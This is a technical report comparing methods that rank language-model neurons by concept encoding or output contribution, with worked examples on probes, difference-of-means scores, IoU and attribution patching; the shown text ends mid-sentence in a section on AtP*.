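# Comparing neuron-attribution and probing methods: common interfaces, evaluation and reproducibility

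## Neurons, concepts and the questions a ranking can answer

Each neuron in a neural network takes a numerical value for every input. Neuron-level interpretation is the study of what these individual values represent and what they do. Most of its methods take a trained language model and a property of words, such as being a past-tense verb, and rank all the neurons by how they score for that property. Researchers then study the top-ranked neurons.

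Many such methods exist, and they often return different lists of top neurons for the same model. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) compares six of them. On the BERT model, one pair of methods shared up to 66% of their top neurons, while another pair shared at most 30%. Whether this disagreement is a problem depends on what each list was meant to show.

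### From a word to a ranking

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a row of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which outputs a new vector for every token. BERT-base has 12 layers, and its vectors have 768 entries. For the token "published" in "The agency published the report", layer 7 therefore outputs 768 numbers. Each number is the activation of one neuron on that token, which Fan and colleagues write as $z(n, w)$ for neuron $n$ and token $w$. The same word has different activations in another sentence because the vectors also reflect the context.

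The concept $C$ comes from outside the model. A person or a tagging program labels each token in a collection of sentences, for example as a past-tense verb or not. A method uses these labels and the model's activations to give each neuron $n$ a score $R(n, C)$. Sorting the neurons by score gives a ranking, and the first $k$ neurons are its top-k set.

No method can find the most informative subset of neurons by checking every possibility. There are 294,528 ways to pick two neurons out of 768, and roughly $2 \times 10^{22}$ ways to pick ten. The problem is NP-hard, as Antverg and Belinkov (2021) point out in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, so every practical ranking is an approximation. Also, the best set of ten may not contain the best pair, in which case no single ranking is right at every $k$.

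Real tense neurons exist, but they can respond to more than tense. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, found one in an older, recurrent English–Arabic translation model. Its activation was positive on "recognizes" and "recalls" and negative on "published", "disbursed" and "held". Since "held" has no "-ed" ending, the neuron was probably tracking more than spelling. But it was also weakly positive on "videos" and "punishments", presumably because of the final "s". It predicted tense with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of 0.56.

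Groups of neurons do better than single neurons. *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020) reports that two neurons in multilingual BERT are enough to largely separate English past from present. Grammatical properties of this kind took about 35 of the 768 neurons, averaged over 36 languages. The number varies with the concept and the model. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) reports that information about nouns, verbs and adjectives was spread over several dozen neurons of a translation model, while some other properties needed just a couple. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) found such information more localized in XLNet than in BERT. A fixed $k$ therefore leaves out relevant neurons for some concepts and includes mostly irrelevant ones for others.

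### Two things called a neuron

So far, "neuron" has meant one entry of a layer's output vector. This fits the broad definition in the survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021), which counts any dimension of any component's output as a neuron, so a BERT-base layer has 768 neurons and each of its attention heads has 64. Much recent work uses the word differently. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reserves it for a unit inside the MLP, also called the feed-forward network.

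The MLP is one of the two main parts of a layer; the other is attention, which moves information between tokens. The MLP works on one token at a time. It multiplies the token's vector $x$ by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original length:

$$s = \sigma(x W_{\text{in}}), \qquad \text{output} = s W_{\text{out}}$$

Each entry of $s$ is the activation of one MLP neuron. Many newer models add a gating matrix, which changes how the model computes $s$, but each entry is still one neuron's activation. One set of weights determines what a neuron responds to, and another determines what it adds to the token's vector when it is active.

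The two meanings give different counts for the same model. For Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists 4,096 neurons per layer, which are output dimensions. *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP Neurons*, a dataset of text snippets for the model's predecessor, which has the same shape, covers 458,752 MLP neurons, or 14,336 in each of 32 layers. The table compares the two counts. The layer count and output size of the smallest model come from *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025), and the per-layer figures for the larger two come from *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026). The totals for the larger two are the per-layer figures multiplied by the number of layers.

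| Model | Layers | Output dimensions per layer | MLP neurons per layer | MLP neurons in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 4,096 | 14,336 | 458,752 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | 8,192 | 28,672 | 2,293,760 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 126 | 16,384 | 53,248 | 6,709,248 |

A ranking of output dimensions cannot be compared with a ranking of MLP neurons. An active MLP neuron can add to all 4,096 output dimensions, and each output dimension sums what all 14,336 MLP neurons, the attention heads and the earlier layers have added to it. So no MLP neuron, including neuron 300, corresponds to output dimension 300. It is easy to compare the rankings by mistake because both are lists of integers, and a script that intersects them will return a meaningless number.

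The meaning of a top-k set also depends on how many neurons it is drawn from. A hundred neurons are 13% of a BERT-base layer's output but only 0.7% of the MLP neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

### Encoded, used, or contributing to this output

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control how a language model handles subject–verb agreement. This figure is not directly comparable with the 35 neurons that Torroba Hennigen and colleagues needed, on average, to read a grammatical property from the activations. The two studies count different units, and the 100 neurons were enough to change what the model does, not just to read a property.

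There are three questions here, and for the past tense they run as follows.

1. Is the concept encoded in the neuron? It is if an observer who sees only the neuron's activation can tell, better than by guessing, whether the verb is in the past tense.
2. Does the model use it? It does if the later layers rely on that activation for tense, so that changing it changes the tense of what the model produces.
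3. Does the neuron contribute to this particular output? In one given sentence, the neuron may have raised the score of "published" over "publishes", or lowered it, or done nothing.

A neuron can encode a concept without the model using it. For example, its activation can vary with tense as a by-product of something else and have no effect on later computation. Antverg and Belinkov found that encoded and used information overlap but are not the same. The only direct way to test whether the model uses a neuron's information is to change activations while the model runs and watch the output. Bau and colleagues did this in an English–Spanish translation model. When they changed the activation of the single neuron most predictive of tense on past-tense verbs, the translation came out in the present in 820 of 1,225 cases, or 67%. The reverse change worked 49% of the time. These results show that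 the model uses the tense information this neuron encodes. For grammatical gender, changing the five most predictive neurons succeeded only 21% of the time. Bau and colleagues suspect that gender is spread over more neurons, though changing more of them did not help.

The third question is narrower than the second because it concerns one output on one input. A neuron can raise the score of "published" because the passage is about books, rather than because of its tense. Researchers can get closer to an answer about tense by averaging over many sentences and always scoring "published" against "publishes", so that the effect of the verb itself cancels out. The answer still covers only the chosen outputs and sentences.

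The three families of method match these questions imperfectly. Activation-statistics methods address encoding by comparing a neuron's activations on past-tense verbs with its activations on other tokens. Probing methods also address encoding. They train a classifier, the probe, to predict tense from the activations and rank neurons by their role in the probe. Attribution methods address the third question by estimating how much each neuron contributed to a chosen output, but they do not identify the concept it encodes. As Sajjad and colleagues note, a neuron can matter to a prediction without anyone knowing what it has learned.

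No family of methods is dedicated to the second question. Researchers either rank neurons by the effect of intervening on them, which is slow, or rank them with a faster method and intervene afterwards as a check. Surveys differ on how far attribution can substitute for intervention. Sajjad and colleagues classify a gradient-based attribution method as "causation-based". Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, divide the field into observing a network and intervening on it, and count inspecting gradients as observation. The second classification seems safer for a comparison, because a gradient predicts the effect of a small change, and that prediction is untested until someone makes the change.

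### Why there is no answer key

Nobody has a correct list of neurons to check each method's list against, and there are reasons to think that no single correct list exists for most concepts.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. Zhang and colleagues trace this to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space that involves many neurons. Other neurons respond to a combination of properties. Bau and colleagues found one that was strongly active on numbers at the start of a sentence but not on numbers elsewhere. An answer key listing the neurons for "number" would have to include or exclude this neuron, and either choice would misdescribe it.

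Redundancy causes the opposite problem. Sajjad and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of pretrained models that grouped neurons by how closely their activations correlate and judged 85% of them redundant. Suppose neurons 12 and 340 both encode tense, and their activations always rise and fall together. If one method lists only neuron 12 and another lists only neuron 340, both are right even though their lists don't overlap. This is why Fan and colleagues hold that different sets of neurons can capture the same concept, and that labelling neurons by hand as a ground truth is impractical.

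The problem can also lie in the concept. "Past-tense verb" is a category from grammar, and the model may group verbs in a way that no human label matches.

Searching for neurons can still be useful. Arora and colleagues accept that concepts need not align with single neurons, but they found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for tracing a model's computation as the features of sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to split activations into more interpretable parts. This result concerns how few neurons a task needs. It does not show that each neuron has one meaning, so it does not provide ground truth for evaluating a ranking either.

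### Five reasons for two methods to disagree

Without an answer key, a researcher with two different neuron lists for "past tense" has to check five possible sources of the difference.

A probing method and an attribution method can both be correct and still return different neurons, because probing tests for a property such as tense in the activations, while attribution measures influence on an output.

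A neuron's ranking depends on the data used to define the concept. "Past tense" can mean past-tense verbs against present-tense verbs, as in Antverg and Belinkov's setup, or past-tense verbs against a random sample of all other words, as in the experiments of Fan and colleagues. With the second set of labels, a neuron that responds to every verb, regardless of tense, scores well. The choice of text matters as much. Sajjad and colleagues describe a neuron that seemed to respond to horse racing until other researchers generated new sentences for it and found that it responded to racing in general.

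Two programs named after the same method may compute different things. Antverg and Belinkov say they ran a slightly modified version of an earlier probing method. Their own method, Probeless, ranks neurons by the absolute difference between mean activations, but the formula Fan and colleagues print for it omits the absolute value. Anyone who coded the printed formula would rank a neuron like the English–Arabic one, which goes negative on past-tense verbs, at the bottom of the list instead of near the top.

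Neuron rankings may be sound even when researchers disagree about which is better. A common test trains a classifier on the top-ranked neurons and reports its accuracy, which tends to favour rankings that were themselves derived from a classifier. A different test can reverse which ranking scores higher.

Neurons with nearly equal scores swap ranks when the sample of sentences or the random seed changes. Rankings can also agree by chance, since two sets of 100 neurons drawn at random from 768 share 13 on average.

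To separate the first four, a comparison must vary one at a time and hold the other three fixed. Chance cannot be held fixed, so its size has to be estimated from repeated runs. Published results seldom allow any of this, because each study tends to use its own sentences, code and test. Sajjad and colleagues conclude that even studies of the same models are not comparable, because there is no standard benchmark.

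## Ranking neurons with probes and activation statistics

Probing methods and activation-statistics methods use the same activations and labels but score neurons differently. Depending on the method, a neuron scores high if its average activation differs greatly between concept tokens and other tokens, if the difference holds on every token, or if the neuron is useful to a classifier that can also use all the other neurons.

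Two neurons and eight tokens are enough to make the methods disagree. Four of the tokens carry the concept and four do not.

| Neuron | Activations on concept tokens | Activations on other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 12, −8, 10 | 0, 2, −2, 0 |
| B | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 | 0, 0.1, −0.1, 0 |

Neuron A reacts strongly to the concept but once in the wrong direction, while neuron B reacts weakly but always in the right direction. The numbers are invented, and the calculations on them, including the L1 probe derivation below, are original to this report.

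### Probeless: the difference of means

Antverg and Belinkov's Probeless method ranks neurons without training a probe. In its simplest form, it scores each neuron by its mean activation on the concept tokens minus its mean activation on the other tokens. For example, if neuron A has means of 6 and 0 and neuron B has means of 1 and 0, A scores 6 and B scores 1, so A ranks first.

Probeless needs only one pass over the data and a sort, the least compute of the methods here. It assumes that the concept shifts a neuron's average activation. A neuron with activation +10 on half of the concept tokens, −10 on the other half and 0 on all other tokens would score zero, even though its activation identifies the concept perfectly. Probeless also scores each neuron independently, so two neurons with identical activations always get identical scores.

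The name covers two different scores. Antverg and Belinkov define theirs for an attribute, such as tense, with a set of values $V$, such as past and present. With $\mu_v(n)$ for the mean activation of neuron $n$ on words with value $v$, the score is

$$R(n) = \sum_{v, v' \in V} \left| \mu_v(n) - \mu_{v'}(n) \right|$$

Only words that have the attribute count. Fan and colleagues print a score for a single concept $C$, with $\hat{C}$ standing for all the other words in the data:

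$$R(n, C) = \mu_C(n) - \mu_{\hat{C}}(n)$$

Two more hypothetical neurons illustrate how the missing absolute value and the wider comparison group each affect a ranking. Suppose present-tense verbs make up a tenth of the words that are not past-tense verbs. Neuron T activates differently for past-tense and present-tense verbs, and neuron V responds to any verb.

| Neuron | Mean on past tense | Mean on present tense | Mean on other words | Antverg and Belinkov's score | Fan and colleagues' score |
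|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | −5 | 5 | 0 | 10 | −5.5 |
| V | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |

The first score counts each pair of values once. The formula counts each pair twice, which doubles every score but does not change the ranking. The two scores rank the neurons in opposite orders. Taking the absolute value of the second score would raise T's score to 5.5 and return it to first place, but V would still score 4.5 for past tense even though it carries no information about tense.

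When there are more than two values, the original score is also not specific to any one of them. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues note that grammatical case can take 32 values in their annotation scheme. A neuron that separates one case from the other 31 contributes to 31 pairs, while a neuron that splits the cases in half contributes to 256. The second neuron scores about eight times higher for the same difference in means, even if that split is of no interest. Finding neurons for the dative requires comparing the dative with the other cases directly.

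### IoU: overlap with the most active tokens

The IoU method ignores how large an activation is once it has passed a threshold $\delta$. It collects the tokens on which the neuron exceeds $\delta$, collects the tokens that carry the concept, and divides the number of tokens in both sets by the number in at least one:

$$R(n, C) = \frac{\left|\{w : z(n,w) > \delta\} \cap C\right|}{\left|\{w : z(n,w) > \delta\} \cup C\right|}$$

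Suppose the threshold keeps each neuron's four highest activations. For A these are 12, 10, 10 and 2. Three of them fall on concept tokens, and the union of A's selected tokens and the concept tokens has five members, so A's IoU is 3/5, or 0.6. B's four highest activations fall on exactly the four concept tokens, so its IoU is 1.0 and it ranks first.

This result depends on the threshold. If only the top three activations pass, both neurons score 0.75 and tie. With a fixed threshold of zero, A still scores 0.6, but B drops to 0.8 because its activation of 0.1 on a non-concept token now counts. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) set a separate threshold for each neuron in an image model, at the value that 0.5% of its activations exceed. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a 2021 survey, notes that zero can serve as the threshold for a neuron with a ReLU,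 a function that turns negative values into zero.

A threshold taken from another dataset can cap the IoU score. If a share $q$ of tokens passes the threshold and a share $p$ carries the concept, IoU cannot exceed the smaller share divided by the larger. On a dataset where half the tokens carry the concept, a 0.5% threshold limits every neuron to 0.01, and every neuron whose passing tokens all carry the concept ties for the top score. Fan and colleagues warn that IoU may also select neurons that are always above the threshold, whatever the concept. This can happen when all neurons share one threshold. On balanced data, a neuron that is always on then scores 0.5, while a neuron that fires on 40% of the concept tokens and nothing else scores 0.4. It cannot happen with percentile thresholds set separately for each neuron, because every neuron then passes on the same number of tokens, apart from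 ties.

IoU also misses neurons that encode a concept through low values. For example, the translation neuron that went negative on past-tense verbs would score close to zero for past tense. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) computes IoU over the range between a lower and an upper threshold instead of using a single threshold. This can detect such neurons, but it requires choosing a second threshold. IoU remains in use, and *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) treats it as the established measure and breaks it down into parts without changing its value.

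### MeanSelect and mutual information

Fan and colleagues propose MeanSelect as a test case for their comparison. It divides the difference of means by the neuron's range on the concept tokens:

$$R(n, C) = \frac{\mu_C(n) - \mu_{\hat{C}}(n)}{\max_{w \in C} z(n,w) - \min_{w \in C} z(n,w)}$$

MeanSelect is based on the assumption that a neuron for a concept has consistently high activations wherever the concept appears. Neuron A scores 6/20 = 0.3 and neuron B scores 1/0.2 = 5, so MeanSelect ranks B first. It takes little more computation than Probeless. Its weakness is that the denominator depends on only two tokens, those with the highest and lowest activations. Without the token on which A's activation is −8, A's score would be about 5.3, almost eighteen times as high. A single mislabelled token could change a score just as much. Dividing by the standard deviation instead would make the score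 less sensitive to individual tokens.

A newer activation-statistics score does not require a concept to move activations in a consistent direction. *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) scores a neuron by its normalised mutual information with the concept label, which measures how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the label. A second score measures the share of a neuron's total mutual information, across the concepts studied, that belongs to one concept. In principle, mutual information would rate A and B equally, because an activation far from zero in either direction identifies a concept token from A as surely as a value near 1 does from B.

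Knauer and colleagues also estimate what chance alone would produce by shuffling the labels many times and recomputing the scores. They keep a neuron only if few shuffles match its real score, with a correction for the number of neuron–concept pairs tested. They applied this to TabPFN, a model for tabular data, using emergency patients' diagnosis codes as the concepts, and fewer than 1% of neurons passed for both scores. Two kinds of sparse probe, which predict a concept from a few neurons, missed the pairs with the highest shares. This comparison favours the new method, because the shares are one of its two scores. The shuffling test is the more transferable part of the method and would also work for Probeless or IoU.

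### Linear probes and their penalties

A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant called the intercept, and turns the sum into a probability. With weights $\theta$, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_w \log P_\theta(c_w \mid z(w)) + \lambda_1 \lVert\theta\rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

where $c_w$ is the correct label of token $w$, $\lVert\theta\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights, and $\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$ is the sum of their squares. The first term rewards correct predictions, and the other two penalise large weights. An L1 probe uses only the first penalty ($\lambda_2 = 0$) and an L2 probe only the second. The elastic-net probe uses both, and its ranking method goes by the name Linguistic Correlation Analysis, or LCA. All of them score a neuron by the absolute size of its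 weight, $R(n, C) = |\theta(n)|$.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues suspected that such rankings are sensitive to correlations between neurons, to the neurons' variance, and to the strength of the penalty. All three are easy to confirm on small examples.

When neurons are correlated, their ranking depends on the probe's penalty. If neuron B has an exact copy, a probe with weight 2 on B makes the same predictions as one with weight 1 on B and 1 on the copy. The L1 penalty is 2 for both probes, so the loss doesn't determine which copy ranks higher. The L2 penalty is 4 for the first probe and 2 for the second, so an L2 probe splits the weight evenly. This fits the usual account, repeated by Fan and colleagues, that L1 finds a few focused neurons and L2 finds groups. But if ten identical neurons encode a concept, an even split gives each only a fraction of the weight, and all ten can rank below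 a single neuron that is less informative. An elastic-net probe also splits the weight evenly between exact copies, because any amount of L2 penalty breaks the tie.

The penalties have to come from somewhere. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, where LCA originated, the researchers chose them by hand. Durrani and colleagues found this cumbersome and error-prone and replaced it with a grid search. For each pair of penalties they train a probe, rank the neurons, and compute

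$$S(\lambda_1, \lambda_2) = 0.5\,(A_t - A_b) - 0.5\,(A_z - A_l)$$

Here $A_t$ is the probe's accuracy when it keeps only its top 20% of neurons, $A_b$ its accuracy with the bottom 20%, $A_l$ its accuracy with all of them, and $A_z$ the accuracy of a probe trained without penalties. The difference between $A_t$ and $A_b$ tends to dominate $S$. For part-of-speech tagging with BERT, Durrani and colleagues report test accuracies of 90.16% with the top neurons and 16.86% with the bottom ones, which adds almost 37 points to $S$. Losing one point of overall accuracy lowers $S$ by only half a point. The search therefore picks penalties that make the probe's neuron ranking score well on the probe's own accuracy. This is reasonable for tuning one method, but it gives LCA an advantage if a comparison then uses the same kind of accuracy as its test.

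The grid search also determines how much compute the method needs. Trying five values for each of the two penalties means training 25 probes, plus one without penalties, for every layer and every set of labels. Each probe takes little compute, since Durrani and colleagues train for only 10 epochs, or passes over the data. Fan and colleagues skip the search and set both penalties to 0.01 throughout.

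When a probe predicts many labels at once, such as all the parts of speech, each neuron has one weight per label, and these weights have to be merged into one ranking. Durrani and colleagues sort the weights separately for each label, take the largest ones until they account for a small percentage of the total weight, and raise the percentage until the set of neurons reaches the desired size. Antverg and Belinkov observed that each label then contributes the same number of neurons. If ten neurons matter for one label and only two for another, the first ten places go to five neurons from each, and three irrelevant neurons rank above five relevant ones. They ranked neurons by their mean absolute weight across labels instead, which worked better in their early experiments. Taken literally, the percentage rule should give fewer places to a label whose weight is concentrated in two neurons, so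 the published description may not match the behaviour Antverg and Belinkov saw. In a results table, "LCA" can refer to a probe with tuned or fixed penalties, for one label or many, with the weights merged in either way.

### Why a strong penalty reproduces Probeless

An L1 probe trained on neurons A and B can rank either one first, depending on $\lambda_1$, for a reason that also links the probe to Probeless.

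Write the loss as an average over $N$ tokens, with $t_w = 1$ for concept tokens and 0 for others, and let $p_w$ be the probability that the probe assigns to the concept. The slope of the loss with respect to the weight of neuron $n$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta(n)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_w (p_w - t_w)\, z(n,w)$$

When all weights are zero and the two classes are equally large, the probe predicts $p_w = \tfrac{1}{2}$ for every token. Each concept token then contributes $-\tfrac{1}{2}z(n,w)$ and each other token $+\tfrac{1}{2}z(n,w)$. Since each class has $N/2$ tokens, the sum comes to

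$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta(n)}\bigg|_{\theta=0} = -\frac{1}{4}\left(\mu_C(n) - \mu_{\hat{C}}(n)\right)$$

At zero weights, the slope of the loss for a neuron is a quarter of its difference of means, with the sign reversed. Each unit a weight moves away from zero adds $\lambda_1$ to the penalty and lowers the loss by at most the size of this slope. Every weight therefore stays at zero as long as $\lambda_1$ is at least a quarter of the largest absolute difference of means. When $\lambda_1$ drops just below that value, only the neuron with the largest absolute difference gets a nonzero weight (barring ties), and this is also the top neuron of Probeless.

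The limit is 6/4 = 1.5 for neuron A and 1/4 = 0.25 for B. The probe uses A alone from 1.5 until $\lambda_1$ falls to about 0.19, where B enters. B does not enter at 0.25 because A already accounts for part of what B could explain. Once B enters, its weight overtakes A's almost immediately as $\lambda_1$ falls further, and at 0.01 B's weight is about 8 and A's is about 0.002. A strong penalty favors A because A separates the averages with very little weight. As the penalty weakens, the probe can use larger weights, and it then favors B because B classifies all eight tokens correctly.

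The L2 penalty gives a stronger result. When $\lambda_2$ is very large, all weights stay small and the slope barely changes from its value at zero, so each weight settles near

$$\theta(n) \approx \frac{\mu_C(n) - \mu_{\hat{C}}(n)}{8\lambda_2}$$

The whole ranking then approaches that of Probeless, whereas L1 guarantees a match only for the top-ranked neuron. The classes need not be equal in size if the probe fits its intercept freely. When a share $\pi$ of tokens carries the concept, the factor ¼ becomes $\pi(1-\pi)$, which is the same for every neuron. If the intercept is fixed at zero, the result does not hold for unequal classes.

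Some of the agreement between Probeless and a strongly penalised probe follows mathematically from their shared dependence on the difference of means. Fan and colleagues, who used equal classes, found that Probeless overlaps heavily with the L1 and elastic-net probes, and they interpret this as agreement between methodologically different techniques. Some of that overlap may come from this shared dependence. It is hard to say how much, because a penalty of 0.01 is close to the single-neuron regime only if the largest difference of means is around 0.04, and because training may stop before the loss reaches its minimum.

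The effect of a penalty of 0.01 also depends on whether the loss is summed or averaged over tokens. Fan et al. and Durrani et al. both write it as a sum, while deep-learning libraries usually average it. With 1,000 tokens, a penalty of 0.01 on the summed loss is equivalent to a penalty of 0.00001 on the averaged loss. Two programs with the same nominal $\lambda_1$ can therefore rank A and B in opposite orders.

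### The Gaussian probe

A probe's weights are a proxy for what a neuron contributes to prediction. It is more direct to train a probe on a set of neurons and measure how well it predicts. A greedy search finds the best single neuron, then repeatedly adds the neuron that works best with those already chosen. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues estimate that selecting the first 50 of BERT's 768 neurons this way requires training around 38,400 probes for a single grammatical property.

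They avoid the retraining with a different kind of probe. For each value $v$ of an attribute, it models the activations of all neurons together as a multivariate Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution with a mean vector $\mu_v$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_v$, and applies Bayes' rule:

$$P(v \mid z) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(z \mid \mu_v, \Sigma_v)\, P(v)}{\sum_{v'} \mathcal{N}(z \mid \mu_{v'}, \Sigma_{v'})\, P(v')}$$

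To get the probe for a subset of neurons, one keeps only the entries of $\mu_v$ and the rows and columns of $\Sigma_v$ that belong to the subset. A single training run therefore yields a probe for every subset. The greedy search still has to score about 37,000 subsets to select 50 of the 768 neurons, but each takes only an evaluation on held-out data. Ranking all 768 would take almost 300,000 evaluations on increasingly large matrices, which is why Antverg and Belinkov describe the greedy step as computationally demanding compared with averaging and sorting.

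The criterion is log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the probe assigns to the correct labels. When the probe is fitted and scored on the same eight tokens without any refinements, its log-likelihood is about −0.85 with neuron A and almost exactly 0, the maximum, with neuron B, so it ranks B first. But it also classifies all eight tokens correctly from A alone, which no linear probe can do. The Gaussian probe gives each class its own variance, so it can learn that concept tokens lie far from zero on both sides and correctly classify the token with activation −8.

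This flexibility requires many parameters. A covariance matrix for 768 neurons has 295,296 distinct entries, but Torroba Hennigen and colleagues include attribute values with as few as 100 distinct words. They add a prior that pulls the estimates towards a simpler distribution and keeps the matrix usable when there are more neurons than examples. Antverg and Belinkov later found that the probe tends to memorise the labels of individual words.

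The Gaussian probe's main assumption is that activations are Gaussian, which Torroba Hennigen and colleagues concede is unlikely. Their estimates of how much information a set of neurons carries begin to fall after a certain number of neurons have been added. Adding a neuron cannot reduce the true information, so *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) argues that the drop must come from the model fitting worse. The two probes that paper introduces far outperformed the Gaussian probe as the number of neurons grew. When the Gaussian probe is used for ranking, an informative neuron with an oddly shaped distribution may never be selected, because adding it makes the probe worse.

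The greedy search also ranks near-copies of a neuron differently from every other method here. Once it has picked a neuron, a near-copy adds almost nothing and drops far down the list, whereas Probeless, IoU and MeanSelect place the two side by side. Because a Gaussian ranking orders neurons by how much each adds to those already chosen, it can differ from a Probeless ranking at almost every position after the first without either being wrong.

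### What standardising changes

Standardising means subtracting each neuron's mean over all tokens and dividing by its standard deviation, so that every neuron has the same spread. The standard deviation is 6.56 for neuron A and 0.505 for neuron B. After standardising, A's difference of means is 0.92 and B's is 1.98, so Probeless ranks B first.

| Method | Raw activations | Standardised activations |
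|---|---|---|
| Probeless | A first (6 against 1) | B first (1.98 against 0.92) |
| L1 probe, strong penalty | A first | B first |
| L1 probe, weak penalty | B first | B first |
| IoU, top four activations | B first (1.0 against 0.6) | unchanged |
| MeanSelect | B first (5 against 0.3) | unchanged |
| Gaussian probe | B first (0 against −0.85) | unchanged |

The last three do not change because they depend only on the order of a neuron's activations or on ratios that cancel the scale. IoU can change if it uses a fixed threshold such as zero, because subtracting the mean moves activations across it. The derivation for the L1 probe still holds on standardised activations, so the probe's first neuron is again the top neuron of Probeless, which is now B.

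With classes of equal size, the standardised difference of means is exactly twice the correlation between the neuron's activation and the label. Standardised Probeless therefore ranks neurons by correlation, and its scores cannot exceed 2. Raw Probeless scores also depend on the spread of the neuron's activations. This is a defect when testing whether the neuron encodes the concept, because an observer who reads the activations can rescale them freely. It is less clearly a defect when testing whether the model uses the neuron. A large change in activation may have a large effect on later layers, but those layers can also multiply a small change by a large weight, and the activations alone do not show which happens.

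However, standardising inflates neurons that hardly vary, so a neuron whose tiny fluctuations happen to match the labels in a small sample can rank at the top. A shuffling test like that of Knauer and colleagues guards against this.

Papers can easily leave out the settings that decide the order of A and B. *NeuroX Library for Neuron Analysis of Deep NLP Models* (Dalvi, Sajjad and Durrani, 2023) describes implementations of all the rankings in the table. It lists only the linear and Gaussian probes as needing training, and only IoU as unable to handle several labels at once. Naming a method from such a library specifies its formula, but a paper still has to state the comparison group, the scaling of the activations and the strength of the penalty.

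## Ranking neurons by their effect on the model's output

Attribution methods need no concept labels. They score neurons by their contribution to the model's output, so their rankings depend on the layers after the one under study. A probe ranks neurons using only activations and labels, so deleting every later layer would not change its ranking.

Suppose a model is given the prompt "Last year the agency" and continues it with "published". To attribute this output to neurons by giving each one a score, a researcher must first make three choices. The first is an output quantity $M$, such as the logit of "published" minus the logit of "publishes", where a logit is the model's raw score for a possible next token. The second is a reference activation to compare with each neuron's actual activation, which can be zero or the neuron's activation on a counterfactual prompt such as "Every year the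 agency". The third is a token position or a rule for combining positions, because a neuron has a separate activation on every token.

### Ablating one neuron at a time

The most direct score comes from running the model twice. Let $z_n$ be the neuron's activation and $z'_n$ its reference. The second run replaces $z_n$ with $z'_n$ and recomputes everything downstream:

$$\Delta(n) = M(z_n) - M(z'_n)$$

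If $\Delta(n)$ is 2, the logit difference is 2 higher with the neuron at its original activation than with it set to its reference value. Researchers call this method activation patching when the reference value comes from another prompt.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that measuring each component's effect directly requires a separate forward pass. Llama-3-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, so it would need that many passes for one prompt and one token position, or about 138 million for 300 prompts. Most attribution methods are designed to avoid running so many passes.

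### Gradient times activation and attribution patching

The gradient $\partial M/\partial z_n$ is the rate at which $M$ changes when the neuron's activation changes slightly. One backward pass computes it for every neuron on every token. If $M$ were a straight line in $z_n$, the effect of moving to the reference would be the slope times the distance:

$$\Delta(n) \approx (z_n - z'_n)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial z_n}$$

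This is the first-order Taylor expansion of $M$ around the actual activation. With a reference of zero, it becomes gradient times activation, $z_n\,\partial M/\partial z_n$. With a counterfactual reference, it is attribution patching. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) points out that interpretability researchers rediscovered this older method and gave it a new name.

Attribution patching's linear approximation can be inaccurate. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared attribution patching with activation patching on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five attention heads with the largest true effects, the average error ran from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. One GPT-2 head ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching.

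They correct the estimate with the next term of the expansion, which measures curvature:

$$\Delta(n) \approx (z_n - z'_n)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial z_n} - \frac{1}{2}(z_n - z'_n)^2\,\frac{\partial^2 M}{\partial z_n^2}$$

For MLP neurons, the correction reduced the error by 56–67% when Zhang and Wang measured the neuron before its nonlinearity, but by only 2–7% when they measured it afterwards. They attribute the small reduction to $M$ being nearly linear in the activation after the nonlinearity. The reduction would also be small if most of the error came from higher-order terms.

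The correction reportedly takes two backward passes per attention head per prompt, while activation patching takes one forward pass per head and is exact. Unless the code shares passes between heads, it makes more sense to replace a doubtful score with a measurement from activation patching than to correct it.

AtP\*, which Kramár and colleagues proposed in 2024, addresses two specific failures of attribution patching. One concerns attention: when the attention weights are saturated, the gradient with respect to what determines them is close to zero, so AtP\* recomputes those weights exactly. The other affects MLP neurons too. A neuron can raise $M$ directly and lower it through a later layer, and the two estimated effects can cancel. AtP\* therefore repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute results:

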